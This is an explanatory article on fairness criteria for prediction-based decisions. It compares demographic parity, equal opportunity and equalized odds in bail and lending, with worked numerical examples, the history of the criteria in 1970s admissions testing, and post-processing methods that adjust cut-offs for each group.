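# Group benefit conditional on the true label: equal opportunity in recidivism and lending decisions

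## What is a group benefit, and what changes when it is conditioned on the true label?

A group benefit is the fraction of people in a group (women or Black defendants, for example) who receive a favourable decision, such as a loan or release from jail before trial. Several of the best-known formal definitions of fairness in computer science require the group benefit to be equal across groups. Some count everyone in the group, while others count only the members who would in fact repay the loan or commit no further crime. The same set of decisions can be equal by one of these measures and unequal by the other.

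### The loan officer and the judge

A loan officer has to decide on an application without knowing whether the applicant will repay. A judge at a bail hearing is in a similar position, and has to decide whether a defendant who has been arrested but not yet tried may go home until the trial, at the risk of another offence in the meantime. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use these two decisions as running examples in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. They point out that a judge can release someone outright, set bail or order supervision, and a lender can change the terms of a loan, but most of the research reduces the judge's options to release or detain and the lender's to grant or deny.

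Throughout, a decision of 1 means the person gets the benefit (the loan, or release on bail) and a decision of 0 means refusal or detention. The *true label* is the outcome the decision maker is trying to predict, as recorded in the data. It is 1 if the person repays or does not reoffend, and 0 if the person defaults or reoffends. Courts usually record new arrests, not new crimes, so the recorded label can be wrong, but for now we treat it as correct. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose true label is 1. The two labels and two decisions combine to give four kinds of case.

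| | Decision 1: loan or release | Decision 0: refusal or detention |
|---|---|---|
| **True label 1:** repays, or does not reoffend | True positive | False negative |
| **True label 0:** defaults, or reoffends | False positive | True negative |

The top right cell contains applicants who would have repaid but were denied a loan, and defendants who would have harmed nobody but were jailed. The bottom left cell contains loans that are not repaid and released defendants who commit a new offence.

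The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of the table's top row that falls in the left-hand cell. In lending, it is the fraction of would-be repayers who get a loan. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the same share for the bottom row, the fraction of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The *selection rate* is the share of the whole group, whatever their labels, that falls in the left-hand column.

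### Two formulas

The term "group benefit" comes with two formulas in the work of Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. They separate it from what they call utility, the profit that the bank or the court draws from its decisions, which they measure by overall accuracy. Group benefit is about the people on the other side of the desk. For a loan, they define it as

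$$\mathcal{B}_z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid z}\big[\,\mathbb{I}\{\operatorname{sign}(\theta(x)) = 1\}\,\big]$$

In the formula for group benefit, $x$ stands for the facts that the bank has about an applicant, such as income and past debts. The function $\theta$ turns those facts into a number, and the bank makes the loan if its sign is positive. The indicator $\mathbb{I}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false, so each applicant who gets a loan contributes a 1 and every other applicant contributes a 0. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and its subscript $x \mid z$ restricts that average to people in group $z$. Since an average of ones and zeros is a proportion, $\mathcal{B}_z(\theta)$ is the share of group $z$ that gets a loan, which is called the selection rate.

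For bail, Zafar and colleagues offer a second version:

$$\mathcal{B}_z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid z,\, y=1}\big[\,\mathbb{I}\{\operatorname{sign}(\theta(x)) = 1\}\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, and $y = 1$ means that the defendant does not reoffend. (The bad outcome is coded here as −1 instead of the 0 used in the table above, which makes no substantive difference.) Only the subscript has changed, so that the average now runs over the members of group $z$ who do not reoffend. The result is the share of these defendants who get bail, which is the true positive rate. People with the bad label are excluded from the calculation, so a judge who releases every future reoffender in a group and a judge who releases none of them can produce the same conditional group benefit.

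Fairness as parity is a single equation, $\mathcal{B}_z = \mathcal{B}_{z'}$ for every pair of groups $z$ and $z'$. With the first formula, the equation is *demographic parity*, or statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. With the second, it is *equal opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced that name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They wanted a criterion that a perfectly accurate predictor would always satisfy. In their lending example, people who repay their loans should have had the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and the criterion places no condition on those who default. They also define a stricter criterion, *equalized odds*, which requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the second formula must be equal across groups for $y = 1$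 and also for the bad label. Any rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, but the converse does not hold.

Almost every dispute about the other definitions also involves *calibration within groups*. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it formally: among people of any group given a score of p, a fraction p turn out to have the predicted outcome. Many lenders and courts make decisions by applying a cut-off to a numerical score. Calibration is a property of the scores, whereas a group benefit is a property of the decisions.

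Someone has to choose how much each cell of the table is worth to the person in it. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) makes this choice explicit by assigning each cell a number of benefit points. If everyone with a positive decision gets one point and everyone else gets none, the group's average benefit is its selection rate. If people instead get one point for a correct decision, positive or negative, and none for an incorrect one, the average is the group's accuracy. A third scheme gives two points to people who get the benefit undeservedly, one to people who get what they deserve, and zero to deserving people who go without. Conditioning on the true label keeps the points the same but changes who is included in the average.

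Both formulas also assume that decision 1 is good for the person who gets it. This is almost certainly true of release from jail but less certain for loans. Mitchell and colleagues note that lending to someone who cannot repay may damage that person's credit score. This problem affects the conditional formula less than the unconditional one, because the conditional formula counts only loans that borrowers repay.

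### A worked example

Suppose a court handles two groups of 1,000 defendants each. If released, 800 defendants in group A and 500 in group B would not reoffend, so the base rates of not reoffending are 80% and 50%.

Under one policy, the judge releases 75% of the non-reoffenders and 25% of the reoffenders in each group. In group A, that is 600 non-reoffenders and 50 reoffenders, or 650 people in all. In group B, it is 375 non-reoffenders and 125 reoffenders, or 500 in all. The conditional benefit is 75% in both groups and the false positive rate is 25% in both, so the policy satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. Yet it releases 65% of group A and only 50% of group B.

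Now suppose the court wants equal release rates and leaves its decisions about group A alone. It has to release 150 more people from group B. Say 50 of them are non-reoffenders and 100 are reoffenders, which brings the totals released from B to 425 and 225. Both groups now have a release rate of 65%, so demographic parity holds. But a defendant who would not reoffend has an 85% chance of release in group B and only a 75% chance in group A.

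| | Group A, both policies | Group B, equal conditional benefit | Group B, equal release rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders released | 600 of 800 | 375 of 500 | 425 of 500 |
| Reoffenders released | 50 of 200 | 125 of 500 | 225 of 500 |
| Unconditional benefit (selection rate) | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Conditional benefit (TPR) | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 75% | 70% |

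The arithmetic behind the table is a weighted average. A group's selection rate equals its TPR times its base rate, plus its FPR times the remainder:

$$\text{selection rate} = \text{TPR} \times \text{base rate} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

The release rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 for group A and, under the first policy, 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.50 for group B. Both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the whole 15-percentage-point gap comes from the difference in base rates. People who think that difference is real and relevant will see nothing wrong with the gap, but people who attribute the difference to how police make arrests will see the gap as the problem.

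Equal opportunity can hold when equalized odds fails. Suppose the judge still releases 375 non-reoffenders in group B, but releases 200 reoffenders instead of 125. Equal opportunity still holds because the extra 75 releases don't affect the conditional benefit, which stays at 75%. But the false positive rate in B is now 40%, compared with 25% in A, so equalized odds fails.

### Which outcome is "positive"?

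Research on criminal justice often uses "positive" and "negative" in the opposite way from these definitions. Risk tools exist to detect reoffending, so their makers and critics usually call reoffending the "positive" outcome. A "false positive" is then a person whom the tool marks as dangerous but who does not reoffend. In the table above, the same person is a false *negative*, someone with a good label who does not receive the benefit. All four cells swap names, and so do the rates. If a high-risk mark means detention, a risk tool's false positive rate is 100% minus the conditional group benefit. The conditional benefit of 75% in the worked example would therefore appear in a typical recidivism paper as a false positive rate of 25%.

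The convention can change within a single paper. Mitchell and colleagues code re-arrest and detention as 1 in their bail example, and repayment and loan approval as 1 in their lending example, so that a match between label and decision always means a correct decision. As a result, the share of deserving people who get the benefit is the true positive rate in lending but the true negative rate in bail. The convention can also change between two papers by the same team in the same year. In the paper that contains the two formulas, a label of 1 means that the defendant does not reoffend. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues made reoffending the positive class when they trained a classifier on real recidivism data.

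The field's most famous figures also need converting into group benefits. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10, with 10 as the highest risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a "false positive rate" of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. These rates cover only defendants who did not reoffend within two years. In that group, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score. If a low score counts as the benefit, the group benefit conditional on not reoffending was about 55% for Black defendants and 77% for white defendants. ProPublica counted scores rather than releases, and a judge may release a high scorer or keep a low scorer in jail.

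Denominators cause as much confusion as labels do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by everybody predicted to have it. That quantity is usually called the false discovery rate, and Zafar and colleagues list it separately from the false positive rate. Under the first policy in the worked example, the judge detains 350 people in group A, of whom 200 would not have reoffended, and 500 people in group B, of whom 125 would not have. The false discovery rate is therefore 57% in A and 25% in B, while the false positive rate, which divides by the number of non-reoffenders, is 25% in both. An auditor who used the wrong denominator would report a large disparity against group A under a policy that meets equalized odds exactly.

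The conditional benefit can be misread in a similar way. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017), a survey of fairness definitions, describes it as the proportion of a group receiving the beneficial output "for whom the true label is the same". A reader could take that to mean the share of recipients who have the good label. In the example, that share is 92% in group A (600 of the 650 people released) and 75% in group B (375 of 500). Elsewhere, the survey formally defines equal opportunity in the standard way, with the people who have the good label as the denominator.

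### The label arrives after the decision

No judge can carry out the instruction "release 75% of the non-reoffenders", because nobody at the bail hearing knows who will reoffend. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the decision procedure cannot distinguish between people with the same recorded characteristics, even though some of them will reoffend and others will not. The judge can instead release everyone whose estimated risk is below a cut-off. The percentage of non-reoffenders released then depends on the cut-off and on how well the estimates separate them from reoffenders. A court can compute this percentage once the outcomes are known, or estimate it beforehand from past cases with known outcomes.

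Demographic parity is much easier to check than equal opportunity. As Gajane and Pechenizkiy note, it does not depend on the label, so anyone with a list of decisions and group memberships can check it on the day of the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues add that, for this reason, a gap in overall detention rates may be more visible to the public than a gap among people who would have committed no crime.

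For some people, the true label is never observed. An applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay it, and a defendant in jail has little chance to be arrested again. In group B under the first policy, the court's records would show 500 released defendants, 375 of whom did not reoffend. They would also show 500 detained defendants with no outcome, and nothing would distinguish the 125 non-reoffenders among them from the rest. The records would therefore provide the numerator of the conditional benefit, 375, but someone would have to estimate the denominator, the total of 500 non-reoffenders.

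## Why condition on the outcome, and when do the two definitions conflict?

Researchers in educational testing proposed the conditional group benefit more than forty years before computer scientists did. Much like a lender, a college choosing among applicants has to decide before it knows who will succeed, and its main evidence is a test score that predicts success imperfectly.

### Fair admissions in the 1970s

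The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded institutions, and people soon asked whether entrance and hiring tests complied with it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. Anne Cleary called a test biased if using one prediction formula for everyone gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for one group. A college that accepts this definition can admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Robert Thorndike countered in 1971 that fairness is a property of how a college uses test scores, not of the test. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group.

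Nancy Cole (1972), in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, took Thorndike's idea a step further. A journal version followed in 1973. Cole's "equal opportunity model" requires

$$\Pr\nolimits_1\{X > X_1 \mid Y > Y_p\} = \Pr\nolimits_2\{X > X_2 \mid Y > Y_p\}$$

Here $X$ is the test score, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the cut-offs for the two groups, $Y$ is later performance and $Y_p$ is the pass mark. Applicants who would pass must have the same chance of selection in both groups. If passing is the good label, this means the conditional group benefit must be equal across the two groups.

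Cole compared several rules using invented but realistic figures. In one case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Of these, 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed if admitted. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups. The percentages below are Cole's or follow from Cole's assumptions.

| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected | Selected among minority applicants who would succeed | Selected among majority applicants who would succeed |
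|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 4.5% | 23.9% | 10% | 37% |
| Thorndike's rule | 13.3% | 21.6% | 27% | 34% |
| Equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% | 32% | 32% |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% | 38% | 31% |

The single cut-off is fair by Cleary's definition, yet a capable majority applicant is more than three times as likely to get in as a capable minority applicant. Minority scores are lower on average and the test is imprecise, so many capable minority applicants score below the cut-off. Under equal selection rates, capable minority applicants are instead more likely to get in than capable majority applicants. Switching from the single cut-off to equal opportunity would only slightly reduce the number of the college's 100 entrants who succeed, from about 76 to about 75.

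Cole argued for the rule on the grounds that it makes the college bear the consequences of a weak test. If a test predicts poorly for one group, a college that admits on predicted grades will tend to turn away that group's capable members. Equal opportunity requires the college to admit more people from the group until it accepts the same share of capable applicants from each group, which gives it a reason to find a better test. Hardt and colleagues made nearly the same argument in 2016, writing that their criterion shifts the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. Cole acknowledged one limitation of the model, that it counts everyone above the pass mark as equally successful.

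In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, which is now called equalized odds. Research in the field then mostly stopped. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, there were too many competing criteria and no clear way to tell when one was preferable to another. Some leading figures, including Thorndike, had concluded that the choice depended on a person's values and that statistics could not settle it.

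### Three versions in 2016

In autumn 2016, three teams independently published criteria that condition on the outcome. Hardt and colleagues compared rates of yes/no decisions, as equal opportunity and equalized odds require. Kleinberg and colleagues compared average scores. They call scores *balanced for the positive class* if people who have the predicted property receive the same average score in each group, and *balanced for the negative class* if the same is true of people who lack it. In their bail example, the predicted property is re-arrest, so the negative class is the non-reoffenders, who have label 1 in this text.

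Non-reoffenders in two groups can have the same average estimated risk but different release rates. Suppose every non-reoffender in group A has an estimated risk of 30%, while half of group B's are at 10% and the other half at 50%. Both averages are 30%, so the scores are balanced for non-reoffenders, but a judge who releases everyone below 40% will release all of A's non-reoffenders and only half of B's. Release rates can also be equal when the averages differ. If A's non-reoffenders were all at 10% and B's all at 30%, the same judge would release every one of them.

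The two approaches are the same when the only possible scores are 0 and 1, because an average of zeros and ones is a rate. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter condition for scores, which requires the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome to be the same in each group. Any single cut-off then gives the groups equal rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' main result is that balance conflicts with calibration, which the other two teams did not require.

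Zafar and colleagues started from errors. Their term *disparate mistreatment* covers any difference between groups in how often a classifier is wrong, and they list five ways to measure it:

- the overall error rate
- the false positive rate
- the false negative rate
- the false discovery rate (errors as a share of positive decisions)
- the false omission rate (errors as a share of negative decisions)

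The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so equal opportunity means no disparate mistreatment in false negative rates. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false negative rates for loans, so that lenders do not turn away deserving applicants from one group more often than another. For pretrial decisions, where they count dangerousness as positive, they suggest equal false *positive* rates because they consider jailing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. If we treat release as the benefit and not reoffending as the good label, both suggestions amount to equal opportunity.

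They illustrate the idea with three men and three women, two of each armed, whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One classifier stops both armed men, one armed woman and the only unarmed woman. If not being stopped is the benefit, a third of each group receives it, so demographic parity holds. But the group benefit conditional on being unarmed is 100% for men and 0% for women.

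### Is demographic parity too weak, too strong, or both?

Hardt and colleagues abandoned demographic parity because it allows a lender to choose qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, provided the lender accepts the same percentage of each. It can also rule out a predictor that makes no mistakes. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls the criterion too weak for the first reason and too strong for the second.

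The complaint about careless selection goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). One practice they wanted to prevent, which they called the "self-fulfilling prophecy", was doing business with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) explains that a decision maker can deliberately build up a bad track record for a group by selecting its members at random instead of choosing the qualified ones.

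The worked example from the previous section shows how this could happen. The court releases 650 of the 1,000 defendants in group A, and 600 of them do not reoffend. Suppose it also releases 65% of the defendants in group B, but chooses them by lottery. On average, 325 of those released from B do not reoffend and 325 do. Demographic parity holds, but half of the people released from B reoffend, compared with 8% of those released from A. Someone who later reads the court's records might well conclude that B's defendants should stay in jail.

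This lottery violates equal opportunity, because a non-reoffender has a 75% chance of release in A and only a 65% chance in B. But if the lottery releases 75% of group B, equal opportunity holds, so it also permits careless selection. It rules out carelessness only when the non-reoffenders of one group end up worse off than those of the other. The more generous lottery harms the court and the public, since 375 reoffenders go free. Equalized odds would rule out even this lottery, because the false positive rate is 75% in B and 25% in A.

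*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) defends demographic parity by proposing to combine it with a requirement to make decisions as useful as possible. A court that aims for accuracy will not select defendants at random if it can tell which ones are higher risk. This is a good response to lazy selection, but it is less convincing when the decision maker has little or no data on one group, because the best available rule for that group may be hardly better than random selection. Hardt and colleagues think careless selection can arise this way without any bad intent. The requirement also does not stop a decision maker who wants the group to fail.

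A court that made no mistakes illustrates the perfect-predictor objection. It would release 800 people from A and 500 from B. To equalize the release rates, it would have to make at least 300 wrong decisions, by jailing people from A who would not reoffend, releasing people from B who would, or both. Some institutions apply a looser standard, which requires the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes. The court would fail that test too (its release rates are 80% for A and 50% for B, a ratio of 62.5%), and passing would require at least 140 mistakes. It already satisfies equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 100% for both groups.

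No court predicts perfectly, though, and parity reduces accuracy less when predictions are poor. In the worked example, moving from equal conditional benefit to equal release rates added 50 wrong decisions among 2,000 defendants. Hardt and colleagues are right that the loss can be substantial, but its size depends on the base rates as well as the quality of the predictions.

Whether the objection succeeds also depends on what people want from a fairness criterion. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) both describe demographic parity as "non-conservative", meaning that it often forces a change in the status quo. Hardt and colleagues hold that a predictor that matches the actual outcomes can hardly be discriminatory. Someone who thinks injustice produced those outcomes may want the change that parity forces, and can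 reject the objection even if they accept its arithmetic.

### Where a gap in selection rates comes from

The conflict between the two definitions follows from the weighted average in the previous section. With $S$ for a group's selection rate and $\pi$ for its base rate, it reads

$$S = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's leaves

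$$S_A - S_B = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

In the worked example the gap is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which matches the release rates of 65% and 50%.

The factor TPR − FPR measures how well the decisions separate people with good and bad labels. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a lottery. Under equalized odds, a more accurate rule therefore produces a larger gap in selection rates, up to the full difference in base rates.

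The formula also shows that equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the decisions are unrelated to the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues state a version of this for scores, in which balance for both classes is inconsistent with equal average scores across whole groups when base rates differ. Their statement needs an exception for the case where everyone gets the same score, because all the averages are then equal whatever the base rates are.

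Equal opportunity leaves the false positive rates free, so a more general formula is needed. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the gap into three parts:

$$S_A - S_B = \pi_A(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) + (1-\pi_A)(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) + (\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B)$$

The terms on the right give the contributions of unequal true positive rates, unequal false positive rates and unequal base rates. Suppose group A has the higher base rate and the decisions in group B are better than chance. The base-rate term is then positive, so the selection rates can be equal only if the other terms cancel it. That requires group B to have a higher true positive rate, a higher false positive rate, or both.

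In the worked example, the court that equalized its release rates released 85% of B's non-reoffenders and 45% of B's reoffenders, compared with 75% and 25% in A. The three terms are −0.08, −0.04 and +0.12, which add up to zero.

Equal opportunity and demographic parity can also hold together. If both groups keep a true positive rate of 75% and a release rate of 65%, group B's false positive rate must satisfy 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × FPR = 0.65, so it is 55%. The court would release 600 non-reoffenders and 50 reoffenders from A, and 375 non-reoffenders and 275 reoffenders from B. The terms in the formula are then 0, −0.06 and +0.06.

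A court seems to have little reason to want this policy, which releases 150 more reoffenders from B than the original policy did but no more non-reoffenders. Relaxing the cut-off for B would release more people of both kinds and raise the true positive rate above 75%. To keep the rate at 75%, a judge would have to jail some of the defendants who look safest and release others who look riskier. These release numbers could arise more naturally if the risk scores for B were very poor.

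The definitions can conflict even when base rates are equal. In another of Cole's cases, the two groups are equally likely to succeed, but the test predicts success less well for minority applicants. To admit the same fraction of the applicants who would succeed from each group, as equal opportunity requires, the college must also admit a larger share of the minority applicants who would not. It therefore selects a larger share of the minority group overall, and the conflict comes entirely from the difference in false positive rates.

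Rivas and Frank prove that two groups with equal selection rates can have any gap in true positive rates. In the most extreme case, both groups have a base rate of 50%, and a decision maker gives the benefit to everyone with a good label in one group and everyone with a *bad* label in the other. Both selection rates are then 50%, but the true positive rates are 100% and 0%.

### What happened when a selection gap was narrowed

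Rivas and Frank also trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of US census records. They dropped incomplete entries, which left 45,222 people, and the good label meant an income above $50,000 a year. Nobody grants or refuses a benefit in these data, so the experiment tests the arithmetic and not a real lending policy. The classifiers did not use sex as an input. Their training included records slightly altered to provoke mistakes, so that they would make fewer errors on such records. In some runs, Rivas and Frank also capped the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities.

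These results are averages over three runs on unaltered test records, with a cap from the middle of the range tested. Each figure is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no cap | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| Logistic regression, with cap | 9.1 | −3.0 |
| Small neural network, no cap | 18.3 | 8.7 |
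| Small neural network, with cap | 10.0 | −8.7 |

The cap roughly halved the gap in selection rates, but men were still selected more often. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, men were selected more often before the cap and women were selected more often after it. With the tightest cap and the strongest attack on the test records, logistic regression selected men and women at almost the same rate (a gap of 0.25 points), but the true positive rate was about 20 points lower for men.

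The gap in true positive rates reverses when women's rate rises, relative to men's, by more than the original gap. For logistic regression, women's rate rose by 4.5 points and men's fell by 15.8, a relative change of 20.3 points against an original gap of 17.3. Most of the narrowing in selection rates came from selecting fewer men rather than more women.

The exact point of reversal is uncertain. The −3.0 in the table has a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the three runs, so it is not good evidence of a disadvantage for men at that cap. The general direction is better supported, because the average gap changed sign between the loosest and tightest caps in all eight combinations of classifier and attack strength, and in 18 of the 24 individual series of runs. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have seen steady improvement and missed this reversal.

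### Comparing benefits instead of equalizing them

In the paper that introduced the two group-benefit formulas, Zafar and colleagues hoped, among other things, to avoid lowering one group's benefit to match another's. They treat group benefit as something a group would like more of, and they ask whether each group would choose the rule it gets. Neither of the two criteria they define requires equality.

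*Preferred treatment* applies when a decision maker uses a separate rule for each group. If $\theta_z$ is the rule for group $z$, the criterion for every pair of groups $z$ and $z'$ is

$$\mathcal{B}_z(\theta_{z'}) \le \mathcal{B}_z(\theta_z)$$

Each group must do at least as well under its own rule as it would under any other group's rule. Zafar and colleagues took the idea from the economics of fair division, where an allocation is "envy-free" if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

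*Preferred impact* compares a rule $\theta$ with a rule $\theta'$ that gives every group the same benefit:

$$\mathcal{B}_z(\theta) \ge \mathcal{B}_z(\theta') \quad \text{for all } z$$

A departure from parity is acceptable as long as every group does at least as well as it would under parity. John Nash's bargaining problem inspired this condition. In that problem, two parties who cannot agree fall back on a default, and here the default is the parity rule.

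On artificial data, relaxing parity to preferred impact recovered much of the lost accuracy. Classifiers with no fairness constraint were 87% accurate but gave the benefit to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. A classifier that used one rule for both groups and equalized the benefit was only 57% accurate. Rules that satisfied preferred impact reached 76%. Preferred impact also improved on parity in three real datasets, though the gains were smaller on ProPublica's recidivism data and the Adult data than on records of police stops in New York.

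Both criteria work with either formula for $\mathcal{B}_z$. Zafar and colleagues introduced the conditional formula with bail as their example, but used the unconditional one in all their experiments, including those on the recidivism data. For the recidivism data, group benefit is the share of all Black or all white defendants whom the classifier predicts will not reoffend, regardless of whether they later reoffend. The experiments therefore do not directly test equal opportunity.

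Selection rates follow base rates. In the police-stop data, for example, an unconstrained classifier gave Black pedestrians a larger benefit than white pedestrians, the reverse of what the researchers thought readers would expect. They explain that a larger fraction of the white people the police had stopped were carrying an illegal weapon.

Which policy a group prefers can depend on the formula. In the court example, the original policy releases 375 of group B's non-reoffenders and 125 of its reoffenders, while the 65% lottery releases 325 of each. Under the unconditional formula, group B does better with the lottery, which releases 65% of its members instead of 50%. Under the conditional formula, it does better with the original policy, which gives a defendant who would not reoffend a 75% chance of release instead of 65%.

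## How is a decision rule adjusted to give equal opportunity?

Most lenders and courts already have a way to predict outcomes. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust an existing predictor to satisfy equal opportunity without retraining it. This adjustment, called *post-processing*, uses only the predictor's output and each person's group.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and scores every applicant by their estimated chance of repaying. The scores are accurate for both groups, so 90% of the applicants in each group with a score of 90% would repay.

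| Score | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| 60% | 66 | 44 | 210 | 140 |
| 40% | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| 10% | 24 | 216 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

A default costs this lender twice what a repaid loan earns, so a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. With no fairness constraint, the lender approves everyone with a score of 90% and refuses everyone else. The conditional group benefit is then 75% in group A (450 of the 600 people who would repay) and 22.5% in group B (90 of 400). If each repaid loan earns one unit, the lender makes 420 units.

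### Starting from yes/no decisions

Imagine that the lender has kept these yes/no decisions but lost the scores. It can still change some decisions at random. Let $p$ be the chance that a person with a "yes" keeps it, and $q$ the chance that a person with a "no" gets a loan after all. A group's new rates are

$$\text{TPR}' = p\,\text{TPR} + q\,(1-\text{TPR}), \qquad \text{FPR}' = p\,\text{FPR} + q\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

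The pairs of false and true positive rates that an adjusted rule can produce for a group form a polygon when plotted with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Its four corners correspond to refusing everyone, keeping the original decisions, reversing them all, and approving everyone. For group A, the corners are (0%, 0%), (12.5%, 75%), (87.5%, 25%) and (100%, 100%).

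Each group has its own $p$ and $q$, so four numbers describe the whole rule. The best equal-opportunity rule solves

$$\min_{p_A,\,q_A,\,p_B,\,q_B \in [0,1]} \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\tilde{Y}, Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TPR}'_A = \text{TPR}'_B$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the final decision, $Y$ is the true label and $\ell$ is the cost of a mistake. The expected cost and the constraint are both linear in the four probabilities, which makes this a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Equalized odds adds the constraint $\text{FPR}'_A = \text{FPR}'_B$.

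To raise group B's true positive rate, this lender would have to lend to randomly chosen applicants it had refused, about two-thirds of whom would default. It loses less money by refusing 70% of group A's approved applicants at random. This lowers group A's true positive rate to 22.5%, the same as group B's, but nobody in group B is better off, and profit falls to 175 units.

### Starting from a score

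Scores give the lender better options, because it can choose which of the refused applicants to approve. Each possible cut-off produces one pair of rates for each group:

| Lowest score approved | Group A: FPR | Group A: TPR | Group B: FPR | Group B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5% | 75% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 23.5% | 86% | 25% | 75% |
| 40% | 46% | 96% | 40% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

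Plotting a group's pairs on the same graph as before gives its *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve). A higher curve means the score better separates repayers from defaulters in that group.

Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, which is the height on their curves. The lender can keep the cut-off of 90% for group A and lower it to 60% for group B, which gives a rate of 75% in both. The lender then makes 350 more loans to group B, of which 210 are repaid, and nobody in group A loses a loan. Profit is 350 units, twice what the lender could make under equal opportunity without the scores.

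When the curves are continuous, every true positive rate on one curve can be matched on the other, so one cut-off per group is enough. The lender only has to find the best shared true positive rate. With only a few possible scores, as here, the rates may not match exactly, and the lender might have to choose at random among applicants right at the cut-off.

### Why equalized odds may need randomization

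The rule with two cut-offs does not satisfy equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 12.5% in group A and 25% in group B. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, but two ROC curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone. If we join the points in the example with straight lines, the curves also cross at a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 30%, but profit there would be only 200 units.

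The lender does better by moving group A to group B's point, (25%, 75%), which lies below group A's curve. It can do this by deliberately making worse decisions about group A, for example by giving each applicant whose score is 90% a 95% chance of approval and everyone else in the group a 15% chance. On average, 450 repayers still get loans, but the number of defaulters who get them rises from 50 to 100.

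| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 500 | 100 | 75%, 22.5% | 12.5%, 1.7% | 420 |
| Equal opportunity, from yes/no decisions | 150 | 100 | 22.5%, 22.5% | 3.8%, 1.7% | 175 |
| Equal opportunity, from scores | 500 | 450 | 75%, 75% | 12.5%, 25% | 350 |
| Equalized odds, from scores | 550 | 450 | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 250 |

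In general, a rule can satisfy equalized odds only at points that every group can reach. The best of these points lie on whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate, so the group with the worst predictions limits the results for every group. Group B gains nothing from the random decisions about group A until the lender improves its predictions for group B.

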